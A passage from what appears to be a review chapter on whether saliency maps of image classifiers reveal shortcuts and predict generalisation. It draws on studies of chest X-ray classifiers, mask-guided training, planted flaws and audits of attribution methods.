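The evidence is indirect, because the 0.88 is an average over several kinds of models, not just DINO. Models that learned without labels and then had all their layers trained on ImageNet reached 0.95, slightly above the ordinary models they were compared with. The final layer may therefore have been the problem.

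*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) compared 84 networks with records of the image regions that people use to recognise objects. The more accurate a network was on ImageNet, the less the regions it relied on matched the human ones. Since Hesse and colleagues found that accuracy and robustness tend to rise together, ranking networks by how closely their maps match the regions people use could favour the less robust networks. This is a conjecture, because the two studies used different sets of networks and neither compared the maps with robustness directly.

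Changing how a network is trained can improve both its saliency maps and its robustness. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) trained ten networks on images that combined objects with new backgrounds. For most of them, the saliency maps shifted towards the object and accuracy fell less when the background changed. The usual reading of the maps did not hold for Swin transformers, whose Grad-CAM maps put less weight on the object than an even spread would have. Nauen and colleagues attribute this to the implementation of Grad-CAM.

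*Saliency-R1* (2026) reports a similar agreement for a vision-language model, which takes an image and text and answers in text. The researchers rewarded the model in training for saliency maps that aligned with the relevant region. The rewarded model lost more accuracy than the original when they added noise to the object, and less when they added it to the background. Both studies compare two versions of the same network, which is easier than ranking networks with different designs and training.

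### Confident answers from scattered pixels

A saliency map that highlights the object is reassuring partly because people can recognise what it marks. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, showed that a classifier may not need anything a person would recognise. It can find strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that are meaningless to people, which they call overinterpretation.

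CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Researchers repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal reduced a network's confidence least, until only 5% of each image's pixels remained. The networks classified these reduced images almost as accurately as the full ones. Four people who tried the same task with 100 images averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

To check whether the remaining pixels contained real statistical signal, the researchers trained new networks only on these small subsets of pixels and tested them on similar subsets from unseen images. As a control, they trained other networks on random pixels.

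| Network | Full images | Same network, selected 5% | New network trained on selected 5% | New network trained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels carry valid signal that generalises to new images. This result is probably weaker than it looks, because the original network also selected the test images' pixels to preserve its own answer. A new network may therefore be able to learn that answer from the positions of the remaining pixels. Random pixels avoid this problem, and the 50% to 54% accuracy on them shows that even very sparse pixels contain a good deal of real signal.

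The selected pixels also depend on the network. Another ResNet18 trained on full images classified only 25.8% of these pixel subsets correctly, compared with 94.8% for the network that selected them.

On ImageNet, a new Inception network trained on only 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for the original network on full images. The pixels that were enough for a confident classification were often near the edge of the photograph. For a pizza, they were mostly on the rim of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. As with the goldfinch, other parts of the same image may also be enough.

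Carter and colleagues see this as a warning for designers of attribution methods. If a network relies on scattered pixels, a faithful map should look like nonsense. A method that favours smooth regions on recognisable objects may produce a more convincing map that hides this reliance.

They also found that randomly dropping a fifth of the pixels, in both training and testing, made the networks need more of the image to give a confident answer. For ResNet20, dropping pixels reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 92.5% to 91.0% but raised accuracy on images with noise, blur and other corruption from 69.4% to 75.5%.

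## Chest X-rays from another hospital, and training networks to look at the right region

Studies of chest X-rays did much to popularise saliency maps as a way to diagnose poor generalisation. Researchers found that some networks did well on images from the hospitals that supplied their training data but worse on images from elsewhere. The saliency maps were bright on a marker or a shoulder instead of the lungs, which seemed to explain the failures. Other researchers then trained networks to use the region an expert had marked, which made it possible to test whether networks with better maps are also more accurate.

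### Recognising the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A classifier trained on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sites, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

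Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUC of 0.861 without any information about the lungs. When the researchers tested the classifier on each site separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It therefore did about as well in Indiana as at a hospital it had trained on, and much of the apparent drop came from the inflated AUC on the two sites' combined images.

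To test whether classifiers exploit this difference, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia, but varied how the cases were split between Mount Sinai and the NIH. When the rate was 5% at both sites, the AUC was 0.739 on X-rays from those sites and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on X-rays from those sites and fell to 0.641 on X-rays from Indiana.

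The researchers made this study's maps with a different network, which they had trained to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The researchers divided its last layer into 49 regions and calculated the probability, based on each region, that the image came from the NIH. In 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 regions gave a probability of at least 95%. The corners were especially influential, and some maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right.

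The token is easy to see, but the network did not need it to identify the hospital. Most regions of the image contained enough information, possibly because of differences in scanners or image processing. (The number of such regions may be overestimated, since each region of the last layer also receives information from its surroundings.) A map cannot single out one region when the shortcut is present almost everywhere. These maps also explain a network that identifies hospitals, so they show only what a pneumonia classifier could have used.

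Even within Mount Sinai, a network could tell ward images from emergency department images without error. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could use the scanner as a shortcut for predicting it. The researchers noticed the difference only when they looked through the images.

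### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicts the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach with 408 positive images collected from publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did poorly on the first collection, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

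The researchers made saliency maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of using one black image. Some maps were bright on the lungs. Many also highlighted left-right markers, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) reports similar maps, which marked the lower lungs but also tubes, wires and annotations.

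DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to test what the maps suggested. They swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the positive image's log odds fell by 5.63. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's log odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's log odds more. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images, raised its log odds by 6.57.

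Here, as with the copyright tag on the horse photos, the maps suggested a shortcut and tests with edited images confirmed it. But a map that is bright outside the lungs doesn't necessarily mean the network will fail at another hospital. The researchers found that networks can also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 there, a detector that uses it can remain accurate without assessing the lungs properly. Someone relying on the maps would then have a valid medical concern but would wrongly expect accuracy to drop.

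Both studies found shortcuts in networks that did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. To find out whether saliency maps predict this drop in performance, researchers need to compare these networks with ones that have better maps.

### Penalties for using the wrong region

Viviano and colleagues made this comparison by training a ResNet-18 in six ways. Five of the methods used a mask $m$, which is 1 inside the region that should matter and 0 elsewhere. The network needed the mask only during training.

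Two of the methods act directly on the input gradient. They add a penalty to the usual training loss if small changes outside the mask would alter the output. For two classes with probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$, the method called right for the right reasons adds

$$\lambda \sum_i \left[(1-m_i)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\big(\log p_0+\log p_1\big)\right]^2$$

where $x_i$ is a pixel value and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. GradMask instead uses the difference between the two class scores before softmax, $y_0$ and $y_1$:

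$$\lambda\left\lVert (1-m)\cdot\frac{\partial\,|y_0-y_1|}{\partial x}\right\rVert_2$$

The two penalties treat uncertain answers differently. The gradient in the first penalty equals $(1-2p_1)$ times the gradient of $y_1-y_0$, while GradMask does not include the factor $(1-2p_1)$. This factor is zero when both classes have a probability of 0.5, so a network can reduce the first penalty by becoming less confident.

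ActDiff, which Viviano and colleagues introduced, does not use a saliency map. It makes a second copy of each image, $\tilde{x}$, with the pixels outside the mask in random order, and penalises any difference between the network's internal representations $o$ of the two copies:

$$\lambda\,\lVert o(\tilde{x})-o(x)\rVert_2$$

If the representation stays the same when the background is scrambled, the network has presumably learned not to rely on the background. An adversarial version trains a second network to detect from the representation whether the background is scrambled, and trains the classifier to prevent this. The simplest method, called Masked, trains only on the scrambled copies and then tests on intact images. The sixth network, the baseline, had ordinary training.

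After searching for good settings, the researchers trained each version ten times with different random seeds. They made maps with input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. To score a map, they kept its brightest pixels, equal in number to the pixels in the mask, and computed the IoU between those pixels and the mask.

A random map has an IoU of about $s/(2-s)$ with a mask that covers a share $s$ of the image, or 0.33 if the mask covers half of it. Scores are therefore comparable only between networks on the same task.

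### One cross or two

The first task used small artificial images, each with one or two crosses and a box in a bottom corner. In the training images, the box was on the right when there were two crosses and on the left when there was one. The sides were reversed in the test images, so a network that relied on the box would get every test image wrong and have an AUC of 0.

The ordinary network did this. The other five methods all made it rely less on the box, although GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons trained unsteadily and never reached the best performance. Across individual seeds, networks with a higher IoU generally had a higher AUC, as expected if saliency maps predict generalisation.

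The Masked networks were an exception even here. They recognised the crosses correctly, but their maps remained bright on the box, possibly because filters for the arms of a cross also responded to the sides of the box. A response of about the same size in every image would appear on the map without changing how the network ranked the images.

### Enlarged hearts and pneumonia

The second task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from the NIH and from PadChest, a Spanish collection. In training, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest and 10% from the NIH, and the test set reversed these proportions. Earlier maps had highlighted the shoulders, so the researchers used a circular mask that excluded the edges of the image.

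The third task was to detect pneumonia, and the masks were boxes drawn around the affected areas. Here the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam travelled from front to back or from back to front. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases had one direction, and in the test set they had the other. The heart task had 5,542 training images and the pneumonia task had 2,696. The table shows averages over the ten seeds.

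| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: IoU, input gradient | Heart: IoU, integrated gradients | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: IoU, input gradient | Pneumonia: IoU, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
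| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Right for the right reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The usual reading of the maps is partly right on the heart task. ActDiff and GradMask improved the maps considerably and raised the AUC slightly. The Masked networks had the highest AUC, although their maps highlighted the shoulders more than the ordinary networks' maps did. But most of the AUC differences are no larger than the variation between seeds, so this task provides little evidence about which networks generalise best.

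The differences on the pneumonia task are much larger. The ordinary network had learned to use the direction of the beam, so it usually ranked healthy patients above sick ones, with an AUC of 0.20. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68 but lowered the IoU for integrated gradients from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask had the best input-gradient IoU, at 0.17, but its AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing. Three other networks were more accurate, so choosing the one with the best input-gradient IoU would not have given the most accurate network.

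None of the pneumonia maps matched the boxes well, though, so the comparison is between poor maps. Viviano and colleagues also averaged the maps of 500 test images. For ActDiff, GradMask and the adversarial method, the average map appeared to shift from the shoulders and abdomen towards the lungs. Such a shift does little to raise IoU with a small box, so a doctor looking at the average maps might have judged ActDiff more favourably than one looking only at its IoU.

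When the researchers removed the link between disease and hospital or beam direction, the penalties usually did not help and could do harm. ActDiff reduced the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 on the heart task and from 0.76 to 0.60 on pneumonia. GradMask improved the heart maps even without a shortcut, raising their input-gradient IoU from 0.48 to 0.55, but the AUC barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.94.

Viviano and colleagues came to doubt the value of saliency maps for diagnosing overfitting. Their X-ray datasets were small and the shifts extreme, and they tested only medical images. They also noted that none of the penalties would apply to a shortcut inside the mask, and that filters learned inside the mask can respond to similar features outside it. They suggested that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a particular part of the image, in which case no mask could address it.

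### Useful evidence outside the lesion

A mask can also exclude evidence that the network needs. In *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, Parmar, Saab and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect a collapsed lung and tested them on four groups of 4,607 X-rays that differed from the training images in hospital, patient age or both.

Their first masks covered only the visible abnormality. On average across the four groups, ActDiff's AUC was nearly seven points lower than ordinary training's on a scale of 0 to 100. Right for the Right Reasons did one to two points worse than ordinary training. Both methods guided the network to the region a radiologist would point to, but accuracy on new groups of patients fell.

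To find out what else might matter, Parmar and colleagues used recordings of where an expert had looked while labelling the X-rays. The expert had looked at most of the lung area, especially the top, and another radiologist confirmed that the outer parts of the lungs were the most relevant. The researchers therefore drew new masks around those parts of both lungs. For ActDiff, these masks raised the average AUC on the four groups by 6.3 points, which almost made up for the loss.

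Enlarging the original masks without regard to anatomy raised the average by only about two points. With the lung masks and a larger set of 8,540 images for training and validation, the two guided methods finally beat ordinary training on the new groups, by an average of 1.35 points. They were still less accurate than ordinary training on new images from the original source.

This affects how to read a map as well as how to train a network. If a detector compares both lungs, its map may extend far beyond the collapsed area, and an IoU based on that area alone would count most of the map as misplaced. Similarly, in the noise tests on objects and backgrounds, sensitivity to the background did not necessarily mean that the background was useless.

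### Learning the mask along with the classifier

Several recent methods don't need hand-drawn masks. ALIGN, the method in *From Attribution to Action*, trains a second network, the masker, to generate masks. The masker is trained to select a region that gives high confidence in the correct class when everything else is hidden, and low confidence when the region itself is hidden. Its training also encourages small, smooth masks. The classifier is then trained to predict the correct class while matching its Grad-CAM maps to the masks. Training alternates between the two networks.

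The paper supports this approach with a bound on how much the error can change between the training source $S$ and a new source $T$. It assumes that the object determines the label in the same way in both sources, and that labels and outputs lie between −1 and 1. If the mix of labels also stays the same, the claimed bound on the change in mean squared error is

$$\big|\mathrm{MSE}_T-\mathrm{MSE}_S\big| \le 4\,\big|\mathbb{E}_T[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_S[f(x)]\big|$$

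where $f(x)$ is the classifier's output and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images. A classifier that ignores the background should give similar outputs in both sources, so its error should not change much.

The bound is false as stated, and the task with the crosses provides a counterexample. The ordinary network was right on the training images and wrong on the test images. If half the images belong to each class and the outputs are 0 or 1, the average output is 0.5 on both sets. The right side of the inequality is then zero, while the error rises from 0 to 1. The proof goes wrong by bounding the difference between two averages of squares by the difference between the averages themselves.

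One can repair the argument by pairing images $x_S$ and $x_T$ that show the same object with the same label on different backgrounds:

$$\big|\mathrm{MSE}_T-\mathrm{MSE}_S\big| \le 4\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x_T)-f(x_S)\big|$$

The right side is now the average change in output when the background changes. You can measure this by swapping backgrounds, but not from a saliency map, because a gradient near zero on one background guarantees little about a completely different one.

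ALIGN raised average accuracy to 65.9%, from 64.6% with ordinary training, but its results were uneven. The researchers trained on each of four photo collections in turn and tested on the other three. ALIGN was the most accurate of the five methods in eight of the twelve comparisons and less accurate than ordinary training in the other four. Its largest gain over the strongest competitor, nearly five points, came from training on the LabelMe collection and testing on Caltech101. When the researchers trained on SUN09 and tested on Caltech101, ALIGN's accuracy was 65.77%, compared with 73.37% for ordinary training.

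### Beaks, whiskers and matching features

*TIDE* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) trains the network to look at parts of an object, such as a bird's beak or a cat's whiskers. A language model lists the parts that define each class, and an image generator makes an example picture with a map for each part. Software then transfers these maps to the training photos by matching similar features.

TIDE was 8 to 16 percentage points more accurate than the next-best method on four benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers trained on one kind of image, such as photos, and tested on others, such as sketches and paintings. On one benchmark, they also added TIDE's components one at a time, which helps explain where the gain came from.

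| Training | Average accuracy on new kinds of image |
|---|---|
| Class labels only | 49.4% |
| Plus labels for the parts | 49.7% |
| Plus matching the saliency maps to the parts | 49.9% |
| Plus matching the features of the same part | 73.7% |
| Plus correction at test time | 80.0% |

Making the network's saliency maps match the locations of the parts added only 0.2 points by itself, although it may have helped the later steps. A contrastive loss produced almost all the improvement from training. It teaches the network to represent the same part similarly in altered copies of a photo and differently from other parts. This loss uses the maps of the parts to select the features, so knowing where the parts are was probably valuable.

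The correction at test time uses the network's saliency maps. For example, if the network answers "guitar", the software compares the features in the areas the maps mark as strings and knobs with typical features of those parts. If they do not match, the software hides the area that led to the answer and has the network classify the image again. In a test with sketches, this raised accuracy from 74.8% to 82.3%.

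The check left 72.2% of the sketches unflagged, and 93.8% of those answers were correct. These figures imply that only about a quarter of the original answers for the flagged sketches were correct. The maps evidently helped to separate good answers from bad ones. But the check also used the features inside the marked areas, and flagging low-confidence answers might have caught many of the same errors.

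### Keeping the evidence the same when an image is flipped

If a network recognises a dog by its face, it should still use the face when someone flips the photo. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen et al., July 2026) turns this expectation into a training method. For each photo, a search adds regions of it to a black image until the network is confident enough in its original answer. Training then encourages the network to prefer the mirrored regions in the same order for the flipped photo.

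They compared the method with two earlier ones, GC and CGC, which regularise gradient-based maps. All three started from the same pretrained transformer. Six of the test sets contained images very different from the training images, including sketches, artistic renditions and household objects in unusual positions. Average accuracy on these six was 34.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 37.1% with GC, 36.9% with CGC and 38.1% with the new method.

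The researchers also measured how well the sufficient regions matched before and after a flip, using a smaller set of 100 classes. The new method raised this stability score from 0.14 to 0.27, while GC stayed at 0.14 and CGC fell to 0.13. The two earlier methods therefore achieved at least about two-thirds of the accuracy gain without making the evidence more stable on this measure. The score uses a different attribution method, so their gradient-based maps may still have become more consistent.

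R2ET, which regularises explanations with the aim of keeping them stable, had an average accuracy of 31.6% on the six test sets, about three points below ordinary fine-tuning. Jiao and colleagues also applied their own method to two convolutional networks. Average accuracy on cropped, rotated, stretched or shrunken photos rose by 0.55 and 0.33 points, while accuracy on unaltered photos fell slightly.

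### Hiding the background from the classifier

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, August 2026) describes a method that limits what the classifier receives. One network produces a mask for each image and replaces most of the area outside it with noise. The classifier, a ResNet-18, learns to classify both the masked and the original images and to represent the two similarly.

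The researchers tested it on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photos that are unusually hard for classifiers, and on ImageNet objects pasted onto ten new backgrounds.

| Network and input | Ordinary ImageNet photos | ImageNet-A | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 70.22% | 1.98% | 57.23% |
| New method, original image | 69.76% | 1.87% | 57.31% |
| New method, masked image | 68.02% | 2.09% | 59.97% |

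The gain on ImageNet-A is about eight photos, which is too small to mean much. The gain on new backgrounds is larger, at 2.7 points, but it almost disappears when the same classifier is given the original image. Training with masks did little to stop the classifier from using the background. Most of the gain came from removing the background before classification, which lowered the score on ordinary photos by about two points.

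Formby and colleagues can be sure that the masked image was sufficient for the prediction the classifier made from it, because the classifier received nothing else. They warn against reading the mask as a complete account of how the network decides. The mask also doesn't show whether the same region will be sufficient against a different background.

### Do better maps account for the gains?

Guided training sometimes improves accuracy on new kinds of images, but this doesn't prove that a saliency map can predict that accuracy. The penalty used in training can act as a general regulariser, making it harder for a network to fit accidental details of the training data, whichever region the mask covers. One test is to train with masks that have little to do with the object.

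ALIGN came close to such a test by replacing the learned masks with the brightness of the pixels. On new photos from the VOC2007 collection, accuracy was 85.61% without guidance, 86.90% with brightness masks and 86.91% with learned masks, so a meaningless target produced nearly the whole gain. On the other three collections in the benchmark, though, brightness masks did worse than no guidance. General regularisation can therefore explain some of the gains, but probably not all of them.

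Parmar and colleagues' results also suggest that the location of the mask matters. With the same training method, masks around the lung edges helped much more than enlarged masks of the abnormality. This is evidence that training a network with the location of useful information can improve generalisation. The trained network's saliency map may still not show whether the network has learned to use that information. In the pneumonia task, ActDiff received the location of the disease and became more accurate, but its maps matched that location no better than before.

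Training on a saliency map can also make the map less informative. GradMask reduces the input gradient outside the mask, and a network can achieve this by making its output insensitive to small changes there. Removing the whole region may still change the answer, as in the earlier example of a cat score that has levelled off. On the pneumonia task, GradMask raised the IoU from 0.10 to 0.17 for input gradients, which it had penalised directly. For occlusion, which covers parts of the image, the IoU stayed at 0.08.

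The maps of ordinary networks may be more informative because no one has trained those networks to produce good-looking maps. When Viviano and colleagues removed the misleading link with beam direction from the training data, the ordinary network's AUC on pneumonia rose from 0.20 to 0.76 and its input-gradient IoU from 0.10 to 0.17. On the heart task, the AUC also rose, from 0.70 to 0.93, and the IoU from 0.40 to 0.48. But training with GradMask on the pneumonia data that still had the misleading link gave the same IoU of 0.17 with an AUC of only 0.49.

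A stricter test would be to train many networks the same way and check whether those with better maps are more accurate at a new hospital. Viviano and colleagues' plots of individual seeds come closest to this, although they combine several training methods. The plots show a clear positive relation for the crosses and none for either set of X-rays.

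## Flaws planted in a model to see whether maps reveal them

In the X-ray studies, researchers had to infer from maps and edited images what a network relied on. Planting a flaw removes most of that uncertainty. Researchers add a false cue to the training images of one class, train a model, and confirm that the cue changes its predictions. They then know what the flaw is and can test whether a saliency map would lead someone else to it.

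The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) plants a flaw in a classifier of cats and cars by putting a white marker, 5 by 5 pixels, in the top-left corner of every training photo of a car. The classifier is right on 98.0% of a marked test set but only 63.0% of a clean one. On marked images, the input-gradient map is brightest on the marker 96% of the time, and the Grad-CAM map is brightest there every time. On clean images, the Grad-CAM map is still brightest in the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the input gradient. A map that is bright in the empty corner may still be right, because with only two classes the missing marker is evidence for "cat".

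This is an easy case because the marker never moves and the textbook's readers know it is there. Anyone who tests the classifier on clean photos can also find the flaw without a map, by comparing the two accuracy figures.

Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, used cues that were harder to locate. They pasted a ball at a random position into every training photo of a cat, and in a separate dataset they placed apples only in front of apple trees. In networks without the planted flaw, 70% to 90% of the relevance in the maps of cat photos lay on the cat. In the flawed networks, 20% to 50% did, and much of the rest lay on the ball. In the maps of apples, relevance shifted from the fruit to the background. So maps can reflect even a diffuse cue, at least when researchers know which region to measure.

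The maps of the dog photos in the same study were misleading. The flawed networks' maps highlighted the dog, just as the sound networks' did. But when the researchers replaced the parts of the photos that were brightest in the maps with random pixels, the output of one flawed network fell by an average of 0.01 or less, compared with 0.18 to 0.36 for its sound counterpart. The flawed network apparently classified a photo as "dog" whenever it detected no ball, which a map of a dog photo doesn't show.

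### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In these experiments, the person reading the maps already knew the cue. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the reader does not know it. Their example is an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag.

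They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photos of ten dog breeds. In each case they gave one class a cue: a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. To confirm that a model $f$ relied on the cue for class $j$, they measured how often adding the cue to an image switched the answer to that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big[f(x\text{ with cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big]$$

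They called a model flawed if this score was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1 for every class and cue.

They then compared saliency maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. The ideal map of a flawed model marks only the cue. The table shows results on the hand X-rays for input gradients and for guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive gradients backwards through the network.

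| Maps compared | Tag, input gradient | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, input gradient | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model and ideal map, cue present | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Flawed and sound model, cue absent | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Flawed and sound model, cue present | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Sound model and ideal map, cue present | 0.56 | 0.61 | Not reported | Not reported |

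The top row shows that the maps marked the tag fairly well but not the blur, which isn't an object that a map can outline. Even if a map had marked the whole background, a reader would have had to guess that its sharpness mattered rather than, say, its colour.

The bottom row shows the false alarms. The sound models ignored the tag, yet their maps resembled the ideal map of a flawed model almost as closely as the flawed models' maps did. For input gradients on the dog photos, the sound models' maps matched it more closely, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. An engineer who saw such a map could well reject a sound model.

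The second row covers the engineer's situation, in which none of the images contains the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. This is convincing for guided backpropagation, because the two models' maps were very similar. Other researchers had already found that such maps barely depend on a network's later layers. For input gradients the similarity was only 0.37, so the maps did differ, but the comparison lacks a baseline. If two sound models trained from different random starting points also have a similarity of 0.37, the difference does not indicate a flaw.

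### What people made of the maps

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some first learned which false cues the model might be using. Depending on their group, participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, TCAV results, or only the model's answers. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example images, such as pictures with a tag.

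| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, after warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

These are median ratings. Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that the other tools are ineffective, but that slightly understates the effect of the maps, because participants with maps rated the flawed model one point lower than the sound one, even without a warning, while those who saw only the answers rated both the same. The maps seem to have made people less sure about the flawed model without giving them enough reason to reject it. Warning people with maps what to look for did not help them any further.

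### Comparing a suspect model with sound ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, supplied the missing baseline. They trained 12 sound ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random starting points, and assembled 24 abnormal ones. For each photo, they computed how far a suspect network's map $z$ lay from the sound networks' maps $z_1, \dots, z_n$, relative to how far those maps lay from one another:

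$$A = \frac{\text{average of } d(z, z_i)}{\text{average of } d(z_i, z_j)}$$

The distance $d$ approximates how different two images look to a person. A method detected a flaw if the suspect network's average $A$ over 50 photos was higher than that of every sound network. The table shows how many networks each method detected in five of the groups.

| Abnormality | Networks | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation |
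|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Class number printed in the corner of training images | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Hidden trigger (backdoor) | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods detected all the networks trained on noisy images, but nobody would need a map to find those, because their accuracy on ordinary test images was 40% or less. Maps would be most useful for flaws that leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, and the results for those were inconsistent. A method that detected every network in one group could miss nearly all of those in another.

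A backdoor, planted during training, makes a network give a wrong answer when a particular trigger appears. Integrated gradients detected only one of the six backdoored networks, but none of the 50 photos in that test contained the trigger. When Denain and Steinhardt used the same score to separate images with the trigger from images without it, the AUC for integrated gradients was between 0.94 and 0.99. The other attribution methods did about as well. These maps change a lot when the trigger is in the image, but someone who doesn't know the trigger has no such image to try.

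Even when the cue was visible, how well the maps revealed a flaw depended on the kind of flaw. For the networks trained with printed class numbers, Grad-CAM's AUC was 0.53 to 0.55, close to chance. Integrated gradients reached 0.77 to 0.85 for three of the networks but only 0.42 for the one trained with a number on every image.

### Information that a person cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues, objecting in part to the similarity index. In a simple artificial task, they replaced the maps with pure noise, which contains no information about any model. The noise still scored 0.965 against the ideal map, and the noise maps for flawed and sound models scored 0.996 against each other. Adebayo and colleagues had measured almost no similarity between random images, so the index probably depends heavily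 on details such as how the maps are scaled. Either way, a value of 0.6 or 0.8 is hard to interpret by itself.

Their own test replaces the engineer with a second classifier:

1. Train 100 flawed and 100 sound models for the same task, each from a different starting point.
2. Make saliency maps from 70 models of each kind, and train the second classifier to tell which kind a map came from.
3. Test it on maps of new images from the remaining 60 models.

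Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 50% means that the second classifier found nothing useful in the maps. The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier were perfect, its average loss in bits would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}(\text{maps of flawed models},\ \text{maps of sound models})$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two groups of maps follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fall short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

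The experiments used two collections of simple artificial images, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three cues: a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. The maps came from integrated gradients. The columns headed "unaffected images" cover only images that lacked the cue and did not belong to the class associated with it.

| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unaffected images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unaffected images |
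|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

On 3dshapes, a single map of an unaffected image was nearly always enough to identify a flawed model. This worked even for noise, which, like blur, has no outline that a map could mark. Cardozo and colleagues looked at such maps themselves and saw no obvious sign of the flaw. They also tested influential training images and a method that extracts concepts from the network. Both scored above 50% but did worse than the maps on 3dshapes.

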